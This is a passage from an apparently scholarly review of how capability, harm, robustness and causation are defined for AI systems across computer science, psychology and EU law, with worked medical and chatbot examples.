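In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest measuring capability more directly. Their study was written for the Commission's research service and does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. They propose running models on a diverse set of benchmarks and using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns in how scores vary together. A model's position on one or a few of these patterns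 would show whether it is among the most advanced. This treats capability as a latent trait, so Sühr and colleagues' doubts about such traits apply here too. They point out that benchmark scores may rise and fall together mainly because some models had more training compute than others. If so, the new measure would often agree with the existing threshold, and would be most useful for models that do unusually well for their compute.

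Whether a filter counts as part of the model also has legal consequences. If a chatbot's content filter blocks every harmful reply, then in Harding and Sharadin's terms the underlying model keeps its general ability to produce such replies, but the product that the public uses lacks it. Article 51 classifies the model rather than the product. This makes sense if the worry is that someone will steal the model or release it without the filter, but the classification gives little information about the danger from the product as sold.

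A model's own ability also does not determine what people can do with it. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that could not create it alone, but they leave the relation between the two kinds of ability for other work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts several of Harding and Sharadin's terms but deliberately leaves out studies of AI's effects on users. According to a recital of the AI Act, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once it is on the market or businesses start working with it. A regulator who wants to know whether a model lets novices write malware needs evidence from novices using it, and trials with users sometimes contradict tests of the model alone.

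## What counts as harm from an AI system?

Red teams, psychologists and regulators define harm differently. If a novice asks a chatbot for malware, gets working code and never uses it, a red team would record a harmful reply because the chatbot produced a forbidden output. A psychologist who followed the novice would look for a worsening in someone's state and find nobody worse off. A regulator would check whether the event appeared on a legal list of harms.

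### Three working definitions

Designers of safety benchmarks usually treat harm as a disallowed output. They list forbidden content, such as weapon instructions or racial abuse, send the model requests for it, and count the replies that comply. They can do this before release, so they can detect dangers that have not yet injured anyone. But the count does not depend on who reads the reply or what they could have found elsewhere, so instructions in every public library are treated the same as instructions available nowhere else. This definition also excludes harm from permitted text, such as a chatbot telling a man having a heart attack that he has indigestion.

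For psychologists, harm is a measured worsening in a person's state, such as a higher score on an anxiety questionnaire or more loneliness among users of companion chatbots. This is closer to the everyday meaning of harm, but it covers only the people researchers measure. A study of chatbot users will miss a stranger whom one of them defrauds with the chatbot's help. It will also miss damage to a court or an election, because it measures only individuals.

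"Worsening" also requires a comparison. If researchers compare people with their own earlier scores, they may blame the chatbot for a change that would have happened anyway, such as anxiety before exams. A control group solves this problem but gives only an average effect. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that this average can hide harm to individuals. Suppose that at the end of a trial, half of the participants are well in both the chatbot group and the control group. The chatbot may have affected nobody. Or it may have made everyone well who would otherwise have been unwell, and made everyone unwell who would otherwise have been well. The share of people it harmed could be anything from 0 to 50%, and a larger trial would not narrow the range, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot.

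Policymakers mostly define harm by listing events. A list lets authorities count cases and assign duties without measuring anyone's state of mind, and it can include power cuts and breaches of rights. But it misses any harm that its drafters left out or set below the threshold.

### Serious incidents, incidents and hazards

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident". *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI incident" similarly. Under both definitions, an AI system has to lead "directly or indirectly" to at least one of a list of results.

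| | AI Act: serious incident | OECD: AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An incident or malfunction of an AI system | An event or series of events involving the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems |
| Health | Death, or serious harm to a person's health | Injury or harm to the health of a person or group |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Disruption |
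| Rights | Breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of legal obligations meant to protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
| Property and surroundings | Serious harm to property or the environment | Harm to property, communities or the environment |

The main difference is the threshold. If a faulty AI controller cuts off a city's electricity for an hour, this is an OECD incident, but on a plain reading it is not a serious incident under the Act, because engineers restored the power. The exception is breaches of obligations that protect rights. The Act does not say these must be "serious", so even a small breach qualifies, unlike a mild injury.

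The OECD's list also extends further beyond individuals because it mentions groups and communities. The Act's separate category of "widespread infringement" covers unlawful acts that have harmed or are likely to harm the collective interests of individuals. This category therefore includes some harm that has not happened yet, but only where someone has broken a law that protects individuals' interests. Neither list mentions damage to institutions, such as a loss of public trust in the courts.

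The OECD calls a potential danger an "AI hazard". The Act's definition of a serious incident has no equivalent, so a near miss doesn't count, though other parts of the Act impose duties before harm occurs. The table below applies the definitions to five invented cases.

| Case | Disallowed output? | Worsening in a person's state? | AI Act serious incident? | OECD term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tells a tester how to make a nerve agent | Yes | No | No | Hazard |
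| A chatbot makes its regular users slightly more anxious | No | Yes | No | Incident, if mild anxiety is harm to health |
| An AI controller cuts off a city's power for an hour | No | Only if someone measures it | No | Incident |
| A hiring tool unlawfully rejects women | No | Only if someone measures it | Yes | Incident |
| AI-written letters swamp a public consultation | No | No | Only if they breach a relevant law | Possibly an incident, as harm to a community |

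Several of these answers are open to dispute. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined, and that companies have complained about the confusion. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold for "serious" as hard to apply consistently. The OECD's experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months, according to its *Name it to tame it*, but chose to leave some of the scope open. OECD members and other jurisdictions can decide which incidents and hazards to address. Two countries could therefore adopt the same terms and still publish counts that are not comparable.

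The Act's duty to report serious incidents is narrower than its definition of them. Article 73 places the duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as those for screening job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has issued a template for these reports and does not regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Draft guidance on high-risk systems from the European Commission (2025) does not cover the duty of general-purpose developers. If a system belongs to neither group, an event can meet the definition of a serious incident without anyone having to report it under these rules. The number of reports therefore depends partly on which systems the duties cover.

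### Being worse off than otherwise

Both lists require an AI system to "lead to" a bad result, but neither gives a way to tell whether it did. Philosophers have argued about this for decades without agreeing. One, Ben Bradley, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and suggested replacing it with more coherent concepts.

On a *causal account*, to harm someone is to cause them to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or death. The AI Act's list and the OECD's have roughly this structure. But people can suffer harm without ending up in a bad state. If a thief steals half of a lottery jackpot, the winner has been harmed but is still rich.

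The *counterfactual comparative account* avoids this by comparing two outcomes. An action harms a person if she would have been better off had it not happened. The lottery winner would have been richer without the theft, so the theft harmed her. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula:

harm = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

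Here y is the actual outcome, and U is utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person. The sum runs over every outcome y\* that might have occurred under a *default action*, such as giving no treatment. P is the probability of y\* given everything known about the case. The maximum replaces negative differences with zero, so default outcomes worse than the actual one don't cancel the harm. Swapping U(y\*) and U(y) gives the benefit.

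Averaged over everyone who might be affected, the two are related:

average benefit − average harm = average utility of the action − average utility of the default

Two actions can therefore have the same average effect while one does more harm, provided that it also does more good.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease from which half of untreated patients recover and half die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so its recovery rate is 60% + 20% = 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so its recovery rate is also 80%.

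To find the harm, one has to know who dies. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated. For 100 patients, this gives:

| | 50 who would recover untreated | 50 who would die untreated | Recoveries | Harmed | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 recover | 30 recover, 20 die | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 recover, 10 die | 40 recover, 10 die | 80 | 10 | 40 |

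Treatment 2 kills 10 patients who would have lived without it, and treatment 1 kills none. The number of patients helped minus the number harmed is 30 for both treatments, which follows from the relation above.

The figure of 10 depends on the assumption about the allergy. If the allergy affected only patients who would have died anyway, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If it affected only those who would have recovered, it would harm 20. In a randomized trial, all these versions of treatment 2 would look the same, with 50% recovering in the untreated group and 80% in the treated group. Kallus derives the tightest limits that such data allow:

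max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

where p₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.8, the share harmed lies between 0 and 20%. The limits are the same for treatment 1, because its recovery rates are the same. Doctors can rule out harm from treatment 1 only because they know something about how it works, namely that it leaves the patients it fails to cure as they were.

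More information about individuals can narrow the range. A hypothetical blood test shows in advance who would recover untreated. Among those patients, p₀ is 1 and p₁ under treatment 2 is 0.8, so both limits are 20%. Among the rest, p₀ is 0, so both limits are zero. Each group is half of the total, so the share harmed is exactly 10%. Real tests are rarely this good, but a partly accurate one can still tighten the limits.

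Whether the difference should matter is debatable. Richens and colleagues say that doctors favour treatment 1 because a death from the disease and a death from the doctor's drug have different ethical implications. But a patient who must choose before knowing which group she belongs to has an 80% chance of survival with either treatment. If survival is all she cares about, she has no reason to prefer treatment 1.

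To avoid causing harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from utility, equal to the harm multiplied by a chosen weight. This differs from ordinary caution about risk. In one of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that maximizes the average return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalizes variability never adds the $10, because resizing or cancelling the investment always scores better by its standard. An assistant with a large enough penalty on harm adds the $10, which cannot leave Alice worse off than she would have been otherwise.

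### Preemption and failure to benefit

One of the two well-known problems with the counterfactual account is *preemption*, in which an action causes a bad outcome that something else was about to cause. Suppose a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when a rebel group was about to kill everyone in it. Almost everyone thinks the bombing harmed the refugees, but the simple counterfactual account implies that it did not, because they would have died anyway.

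Preemption also arises with chatbots. If an attacker gets instructions from a chatbot that he would otherwise have found through a search engine, the simple account implies that the chatbot's reply did no harm because it made no difference. A safety team may well accept this conclusion, since it wants to know how much danger the model adds, but a court that has to decide who contributed to an attack may not accept it.

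The other problem is that the simple account counts *failure to benefit* as harm. In a standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, a chatbot would harm its user every time it declined to give a useful answer.

Richens and colleagues handle the golf clubs case by making "no gift" the default action. They handle preemption by measuring harm along only selected causal paths. In the drone case, this would mean counting the bombs' direct effect on the refugees but not the bombs' effect on the rebels' plans.

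Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a different repair. On their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a *default utility*, a level of well-being that serves as the standard.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition uses a theory of *actual causation*, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what usually causes events of its kind. The theory allows an analyst to change the event while holding some other facts as they were. In the drone case, the rebels did not kill the refugees. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees live. The bombing therefore caused their deaths, and it harmed them because being dead is worse than the default of being alive. Robin's case fails the first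 condition. He had no claim to the clubs, so his default is having none, and he is no worse off than that.

Holding facts fixed gives the right answer about the drone, but Richens and colleagues point out that it can give doubtful answers in other cases. In one of their counterexamples, a soldier is drowning while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, as he would have done in any case. But if the analyst holds fixed that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so by this definition the officer harmed him.

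Defining harm relative to a default utility can also miss some harms. Suppose a thief takes money from Bob and a colleague replaces it. If the default is Bob's original wealth, he ends up no worse off than the default, so the definition's first condition fails and the theft counts as harmless.

Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues' account can assign zero harm when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, because the obvious default action is what the doctor did. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not a moral standard, and that the comparison in this case should be with no treatment. Beckers and colleagues also object that nobody has explained how to choose the causal paths. This criticism is fair, since Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst, but Beckers and colleagues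 offer no general method for choosing the default utility either.

### Who sets the default?

Both repairs rely on a default that comes from outside the theory. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. Many people would say he harmed the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe. The action and its effects are the same in both places, and only the expectation of a tip differs.

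The choice can also reverse a numerical result. The next table gives the number of patients harmed per 100 for the same two treatments. It adds another assumption from Richens and colleagues' model, that resistance to treatment 1 is unrelated to the allergy.

| Default | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 16 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 16 | 0 | 40 |

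Treatment 1 is harmless compared with no treatment, but compared with treatment 2 it harms the 16 patients who die under it and would have survived under treatment 2. Once either treatment is standard care, a doctor who does nothing harms at least 30 patients. Similarly, whether a medical chatbot that declines to answer harms patients or fails to benefit them depends on whether they were entitled to an answer.

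Applying the definition also requires deciding which alternatives were available. In another case from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead, eight seconds before a collision. Its designers allow drivers ten seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into a fence, slightly injuring him. If the only alternative was to do nothing, which would have hurt Bob much more, the manufacturer can say that the harm was justified. Bob says that he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him, which would mean that a better alternative existed. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the two sides disagree about which alternatives were available rather than about what harm means.

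Different people set the default against which harm is judged in each field. In a trial, researchers set it when they choose the control group. In a safety benchmark, the designers set it through their content rules, which treat refusal as the safe response. In law, legislators set it when they decide which results to list and how serious those results must be. None of these choices is wrong in itself, but a report of harm is incomplete unless it states the comparison it relies on. This should be easiest for trials, since trial papers already describe their control groups.

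### Inferring harm from behaviour

The counterfactual account also limits what evaluators can learn by watching an AI system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether an observer could work out how much harm a system expects its decisions to cause. They assume that the system acts as if it had an internal model of the world, and they call whatever follows from this model a belief, without claiming that the system thinks as people do. They also make the observer's task easy by assuming that the system correctly predicts the results of each decision and that the observer has data on all of those results.

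Even then, the observer can only put limits on the harm the system expects. Consider a medical system that recommends treatment 2. Its internal model has to predict 50% recovery without the treatment and 80% with it. One such model has the allergy killing only patients who would have died anyway, and another has it killing only patients who would have recovered. The expected harm is zero in one and 20% in the other, yet both lead to the same recommendation. (The formula printed in the paper would give 30 to 50%, but it describes the share of patients who would recover either way. Kallus's formula gives the correct limits for harm.)

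The observer learns even less about whether a system meets one counterfactual definition of fairness, under which a decision is fair if the person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that, however a system behaves, its own model could still imply perfect fairness.

Behavioural tests can still detect some harm despite these results. If an observer sees that a system's decisions lower the recovery rate, the lower limit on harm is above zero. But good average results cannot show that a system avoids harming people. To show that, evaluators would need to know how its actions produce their effects, have detailed data on the individuals concerned, or find evidence inside the system itself.

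### One missed tumour

Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute over a system that looks for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it overlooks an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The patient's family and the hospital agree that a human doctor would probably have caught it. The family compares the death with what would have happened under a human doctor. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy.

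The three working definitions classify this death differently. A safety benchmark would not count it, because "no tumour found" is an ordinary mistake rather than forbidden content. Researchers who measured patients' health in a trial would find fewer deaths with the system than without it and report a benefit. The death could be a serious incident under the AI Act's definition and an AI incident under the OECD's, because a faulty reading of the scan led to it at least indirectly.

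Suppose that 100 patients have operable tumours, that a missed tumour is always fatal, and that surgeons can cure every patient whose tumour is found. The system misses 6 tumours. Doctors would have missed 15, including 2 of those 6. The benchmark count is zero, and an incident register could contain 6 deaths. A trial would show 9 fewer deaths with the system than with doctors. On the counterfactual account, with human doctors as the default, the system harms 4 patients and helps 13.

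A reviewer who pooled such figures into a single count of "AI harms" would be adding different kinds of things. The count could include the same death twice, once from the trial and once from the register, and would omit the 13 patients the system saved. Benchmark results would distort the total further, because a red team could roughly double its count of harmful replies by sending a model twice as many requests, without anyone being worse off.

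## What does a robust AI system have to withstand?

An AI system that finds more tumours than doctors do in one hospital may find fewer in another with different scanners and patients. Robustness usually means keeping up performance when conditions change, but researchers disagree about which changes matter and what has to stay the same. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, analysed 560 papers on robustness and concluded that the concept is ill-defined.

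### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, propose a definition to cover the many uses of the word in machine learning. On their account, no system is simply robust. A *target* is robust to a *modifier* if relevant changes in the modifier leave the target roughly as it was. To make such a claim precise, an evaluator has to specify four things:

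- the target, meaning what should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy, its individual predictions or the explanations it gives for them
- the modifier, meaning what changes, such as the lighting in a photo
- the domain, meaning the range of changes that count
- the tolerance, meaning how far the target may move.

In symbols, the target T is robust to the modifier M if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in the domain

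where d measures the distance between the target before and after the change, and α is the tolerance. The term do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m, instead of looking for cases where it already has that value. This matters if, for example, a clinic with bad lighting also treats sicker patients. Comparing its results with another clinic's would mix up the two differences, while changing only the lighting would separate them.

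Every change in the domain counts equally under this definition, however unlikely, so a single change that moves the target too far makes a claim of robustness false. The definition also compares the target only with its own starting point, so a model that is right half the time under all conditions counts as perfectly robust even though it is of little use. Freiesleben and Grote therefore think robustness is worth analysing only in models that already do well under normal conditions.

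### Four kinds of change

The table gives one way to specify each kind of robustness for a hypothetical chatbot that takes a patient's photo of a mole and a written question, then advises whether to see a doctor.

| Kind of change | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Accuracy | An attacker's changes to the photo | Changes too faint for a person to notice | 5 points |
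| Natural changes in the data | Accuracy | Where and how people take the photos | The cameras, lighting and patients of ten clinics | 5 points |
| Rephrased prompts | The advice each patient gets | The wording of the question | 20 rewordings with the same meaning | Different advice for 5% of patients |
| Changes the model causes | Accuracy | Patients' reactions to earlier advice | The first year of use | 5 points |

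*Adversarial inputs* are inputs designed to cause a mistake. Freiesleben and Grote describe noise that people can't see but that makes a model classify moles as malignant with high confidence. Attackers don't need to see inside the model, because an attack designed for one model often works on another. Most defences stop only some attacks, and they may lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

A robust AI system has to withstand natural changes in the conditions where it is used, as well as deliberate attacks. During its development, one model diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified specialists, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

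Freiesleben and Grote do not discuss prompts, but their definition easily extends to them. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025) treats synonymous prompts as similar inputs, on which a robust language model should behave alike. The domain is hard to specify for prompts because there is no agreed measure of how far two sentences differ in meaning. With photos, an evaluator can at least calculate a difference, although researchers disagree about the best measure. Sensitivity to wording, which makes estimates of a model's ability unreliable, is also a lack of robustness under this definition.

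A model can also change the data it will later receive, which researchers call *performative prediction*. If a bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan, applicants may learn to make small transactions that raise their scores but don't make them more likely to repay. If a hospital uses a model to decide who gets treatment first, patients who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, so the remaining patients differ from those in the training data. Developers usually retrain the model on the new data, but then people react to the new model. This cycle can settle at a point where predictions are accurate and cause no further change, but only under demanding conditions. Social scientists face a similar problem, *reactivity*, when people behave differently because someone is studying them.

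Now suppose that the mole chatbot is 90% accurate under normal conditions, and that evaluators obtain these results:

| Change | Result | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker alters the photos | Accuracy falls to 30% | No |
| Photos come from ten other clinics | Accuracy falls to 87% | Yes |
| Patients reword their questions | Advice changes for 3% of patients | Yes |
| A year passes and patients react to the advice | Accuracy falls to 78% | No |

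A security researcher who tested the chatbot only against attacks would report that it isn't robust, while a hospital that tested it only on photos from other clinics would report that it is. Both would be right, but a reviewer who thought they were answering the same question would see a contradiction. Voting among the four results would not resolve it, because each concerns a different danger.

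Even two reports on the same kind of change can conflict. The 87% is an average over ten clinics. If accuracy is 89% in nine of them and 69% in the tenth, the average is within the tolerance but the tenth clinic is far outside it. In that case the chatbot is not robust by Freiesleben and Grote's definition, whatever the average, because the domain covers each clinic. A health ministry might reasonably care more about the average, but patients at the tenth clinic would care more about the accuracy there.

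### Robust systems and robust findings

Measurement invariance, which psychologists check before comparing groups, resembles robustness but is a property of the test. The target is the relation between a trait and people's answers, and the modifier is their group. Suppose the chatbot's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% when evaluators translate the questions into Thai. A computer scientist would probably report that the chatbot is not robust to a change in language. A psychologist would first ask whether the translated questions were harder or had lost part of their meaning, because the fall would then be weak evidence about the chatbot.

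Psychologists often use "robust" to describe a finding rather than a system, meaning that other researchers have repeated the study with different participants and found the same thing. Economists use the word similarly for a result that holds when they rerun the analysis with different assumptions.

Philosophers of science call a conclusion robust when independent methods agree on it. In Freiesleben and Grote's description, researchers gather varied models that all predict the same result, look for what the models have in common, and ask whether the shared part corresponds to a real cause. For example, many climate models that otherwise differ include warming by greenhouse gases, which supports the view that these gases cause warming in the real world. Machine-learning researchers usually test a single model on varied data instead. When they have several different models, they tend to combine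 them to get better predictions and seldom study what the models share.

These uses of "robust" are easy to confuse because each involves something that stays the same while something else changes. Suppose a benchmark, a trial and a hospital audit all find that the mole chatbot gives worse advice when patients reword their questions. The finding that the chatbot isn't robust would itself be robust, because three different methods support it. Conversely, the chatbot might pass 20 tests of rewording that one team wrote in one format. This would be some evidence that the chatbot is robust, but the conclusion would depend on a single method, and a flaw in the format could undermine all 20 results. A reviewer who read "robust" in both summaries could easily mistake the 20 tests for the independent agreement that makes combined evidence convincing.

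### Robustness in EU law

Regulators treat robustness as a company's duty. Article 15 of the AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those from interaction with people or other systems. The article sets no metrics or thresholds.

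It also divides the subject differently from computer science. It puts adversarial inputs, which many computer scientists regard as the central problem of robustness, under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. Bad lighting and unusual wording fit better under the errors and inconsistencies in paragraph 4. Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, but only for systems that keep learning after release. That rule doesn't cover a loan model that stays fixed while applicants learn to exploit it, though the general duty of consistent performance might still apply.

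Paragraph 4 lets companies achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. If the mole chatbot passed every blurred photo to a nurse, the system as a whole might comply even though the model cannot read blurred photos. A computer scientist who tested only the model would find it fragile. As with capability, whether the system counts as robust depends on whether the evaluator judges the model or the whole product.

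Technical standards are supposed to supply the practical detail. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, the Commission's request to the European standards bodies lists accuracy and robustness separately, and companies that follow the resulting standards will be presumed to comply with the law. The robustness standard is at an early stage. DIN, the German standards body, gives its starting date as 4 August 2026 on the project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, and lists accuracy as a separate project that began the same day.

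Work on cybersecurity is further along. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard of May 2026, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers only paragraph 5 and says that it cannot guarantee protection against every attack. There is some time left to finish the rest. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, partly so that companies have the standards in time.

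The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have definitions of robustness, but these differ in what they leave unspecified. One from 2010, which SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* reproduces, describes functioning correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". A newer one for AI systems, which the software-quality site arc42 quotes, describes maintaining functional correctness "under any circumstances". No model could literally do this, because the "no free lunch" theorems, which Freiesleben and Grote cite, imply that every model does worse on some possible data. In practice, a company would have to choose the circumstances itself.

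A draft ISO/IEC standard for neural networks defines a narrower term, *stability*, as "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". This definition does require a domain, but it concerns only whether the output changes. A chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor would therefore be perfectly stable.

### What one score leaves out

Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre expect benchmarks to inform the article's requirements. But after reviewing about 110 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks, they warn against trusting benchmarks disproportionately. One of their criticisms is that benchmarks usually test a model once, without the people and other systems it will interact with.

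A single score can also hide the change that matters most. Suppose evaluators show the mole chatbot 1,000 photos, 50 of them of cancers, first in good light and then in poor light:

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 5 | 95 | 90% |
| Poor light | 25 | 75 | 90% |

Measured by accuracy, the system is perfectly robust to the lighting, but it misses five times as many cancers in poor light. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that evaluators should choose a measure that suits the system's purpose and the consequences of each type of mistake. A shop may accept false alarms from a system that catches most shoplifters. A video filter for children should block some harmless videos if that keeps the harmful ones out.

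A score obtained before release cannot capture other parts of the legal duty. It cannot show how a system will perform after patients have reacted to it for a year, or whether the nurse who receives the blurred photos has time to look at them. Attackers can study a public benchmark and try something it doesn't include. Whether a system is "as resilient as possible" depends on what its maker could have done, so a system might pass a fixed threshold even though the maker ignored a cheap improvement.

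Benchmarks are still worth using because they are easy to repeat after every update, and a sudden fall in a score is a useful warning. But a good score does not prove compliance. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to define the common terms, and separate standards for each field to identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. Evaluators would then have to state their targets and domains openly. The drawback is that "robust" would describe different achievements in a medical standard and a banking standard, so nobody could compare the two directly.

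### Hornischer's limits argument

Even a precise definition of robustness can be impossible for a useful system to meet. Suppose a triage tool sees only a patient's temperature and refers anyone at 38°C or above to a doctor. Suppose also that a referral counts as robust only if the tool would refer every patient whose temperature is less than 0.1 degrees away. For all its referrals to be robust, a tool that refers a patient at 39.00°C must also refer one at 38.95°C, therefore one at 38.90°C, and so on down to patients with no fever. The tool can meet this standard only by referring everybody or nobody.

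Hornischer proves that the same holds for any AI model if robustness means unchanged behaviour within a fixed distance of an input and the realistic inputs form a continuous range. Similarly, rewording a complaint through a series of near-synonyms can lead from "slight chest discomfort" to "crushing chest pain", so a chatbot that gave the same advice after every small step would give both patients the same advice.

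Hornischer's main theorem does without the fixed distance and the continuous range. It leaves open what "similar" and "trustworthy" mean, and assumes four principles:

1. *Factivity*: if a model shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows that behaviour on that input.
2. *Robustness*: whenever a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
3. *Countermodels*: if a model does not show a trustworthy behaviour on every input, there is an input on which it robustly does not show it.
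4. *Moore-closure*: if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the model's resistance to being tricked into it. Resistance means that the model either shows the behaviour already or would not show it on any similar input.

Together these imply that a trustworthy behaviour has no borderline cases. Suppose that referral is trustworthy, and that the tool does not refer some patient but would refer a similar one. Its resistance to being tricked then fails for this patient. By Moore-closure, this resistance is itself a trustworthy behaviour, so by Countermodels it must fail robustly for some patient, perhaps a different one. The tool would refer no one similar to that patient, yet it would also refer someone similar. This is a contradiction, so the borderline patient cannot exist. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox from the theory of knowledge, according to which, if every truth can be known, every truth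 is already known.

The result is harmless for some tasks. If photos of cats and photos of lorries form two clusters with nothing in between, a model can treat each cluster uniformly. But temperatures, moles and symptoms do not form clusters with such clear gaps between them.

Hornischer considers three ways to define robustness. One requires the same safe distance around every input. It satisfies all four principles and so rules out borderline cases. A weaker definition requires only that each input have some safe distance around it, however small. It doesn't satisfy the Countermodels principle, so it allows borderline cases, but it is too easy to meet. A typical neural network that answers "yes" when its calculated probability exceeds 90% would count as robust in its "yes" answers, however badly its developers had trained it.

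The third definition requires the behaviour to persist on most similar inputs, with closer ones counting for more. Hornischer considers this the most promising definition, though unfinished. It can allow borderline cases if Countermodels is dropped, but his example has only two possible inputs. The triage tool's referrals just above 38°C would still not be robust under this definition, because nearly half of the similar temperatures are below the cut-off.

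The principle that trustworthy behaviour must always be robust is also open to doubt. Patients trust doctors who would decide a borderline case differently if the thermometer read a tenth of a degree lower. Hornischer supports the principle partly by analogy with knowledge. On some theories, a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. But a patient near the cut-off may not need that much certainty, especially if either decision would be reasonable.

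The theorem does not affect most of what evaluators report. They can still establish that a small thermometer error would not change a particular referral. They can also make claims about rates, which is how Freiesleben and Grote's tolerance works when the target is accuracy. If 2% of patients have temperatures within 0.1 degrees of the cut-off, an error smaller than 0.1 degrees can change the advice for at most 2% of patients.

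Designers can also prevent the worst reversals. If the tool sent everyone between 37.9°C and 38.1°C to a nurse, an error of less than 0.1 degrees could never turn "see a doctor" into "stay at home". It could still turn either answer into "see a nurse", so borderline cases would remain, but they would be less dangerous. Article 15 allows this sort of fail-safe plan. It also requires an appropriate level of robustness, which is compatible with the theorem, whereas a standard that required the same advice for every pair of similar patients would not be.

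## What counts as showing that an AI system caused an effect?

A robustness test that changes only one thing, such as the lighting, is also a test of cause and effect. Showing that a chatbot caused something in a person's life is harder, because nobody can rerun the person's year without it.

Computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers have different standards for showing that an AI system caused an effect. All three could investigate whether companion chatbots make young people lonelier. A *companion chatbot* is one that people treat as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker designed it for that. A computer scientist might show what makes the chatbot encourage a teenager to stay at home. A psychologist might show that people are lonelier on average after a month of using it, and a court might have to decide whether it isolated a particular teenager.

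### Intervening on a model

With a model, unlike a person, researchers can observe both what happened and the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose they ask a companion chatbot, "My friends have invited me out tonight. Should I go?" and it replies that they should. They restart it with the same random settings and add the sentence "You're the only one who understands me", and it suggests a quiet evening in. Nothing else differed, so the added sentence caused the change.

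This might be true only of that wording, so careful researchers would try many others. That would show that the sentence has this effect, but not how. To find the *mechanism*, the parts and activities through which a cause produces its effect, they have to look inside the model. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the steps of its internal computation. They look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts that is enough to produce the behaviour. They then overwrite values in those parts while the model runs and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

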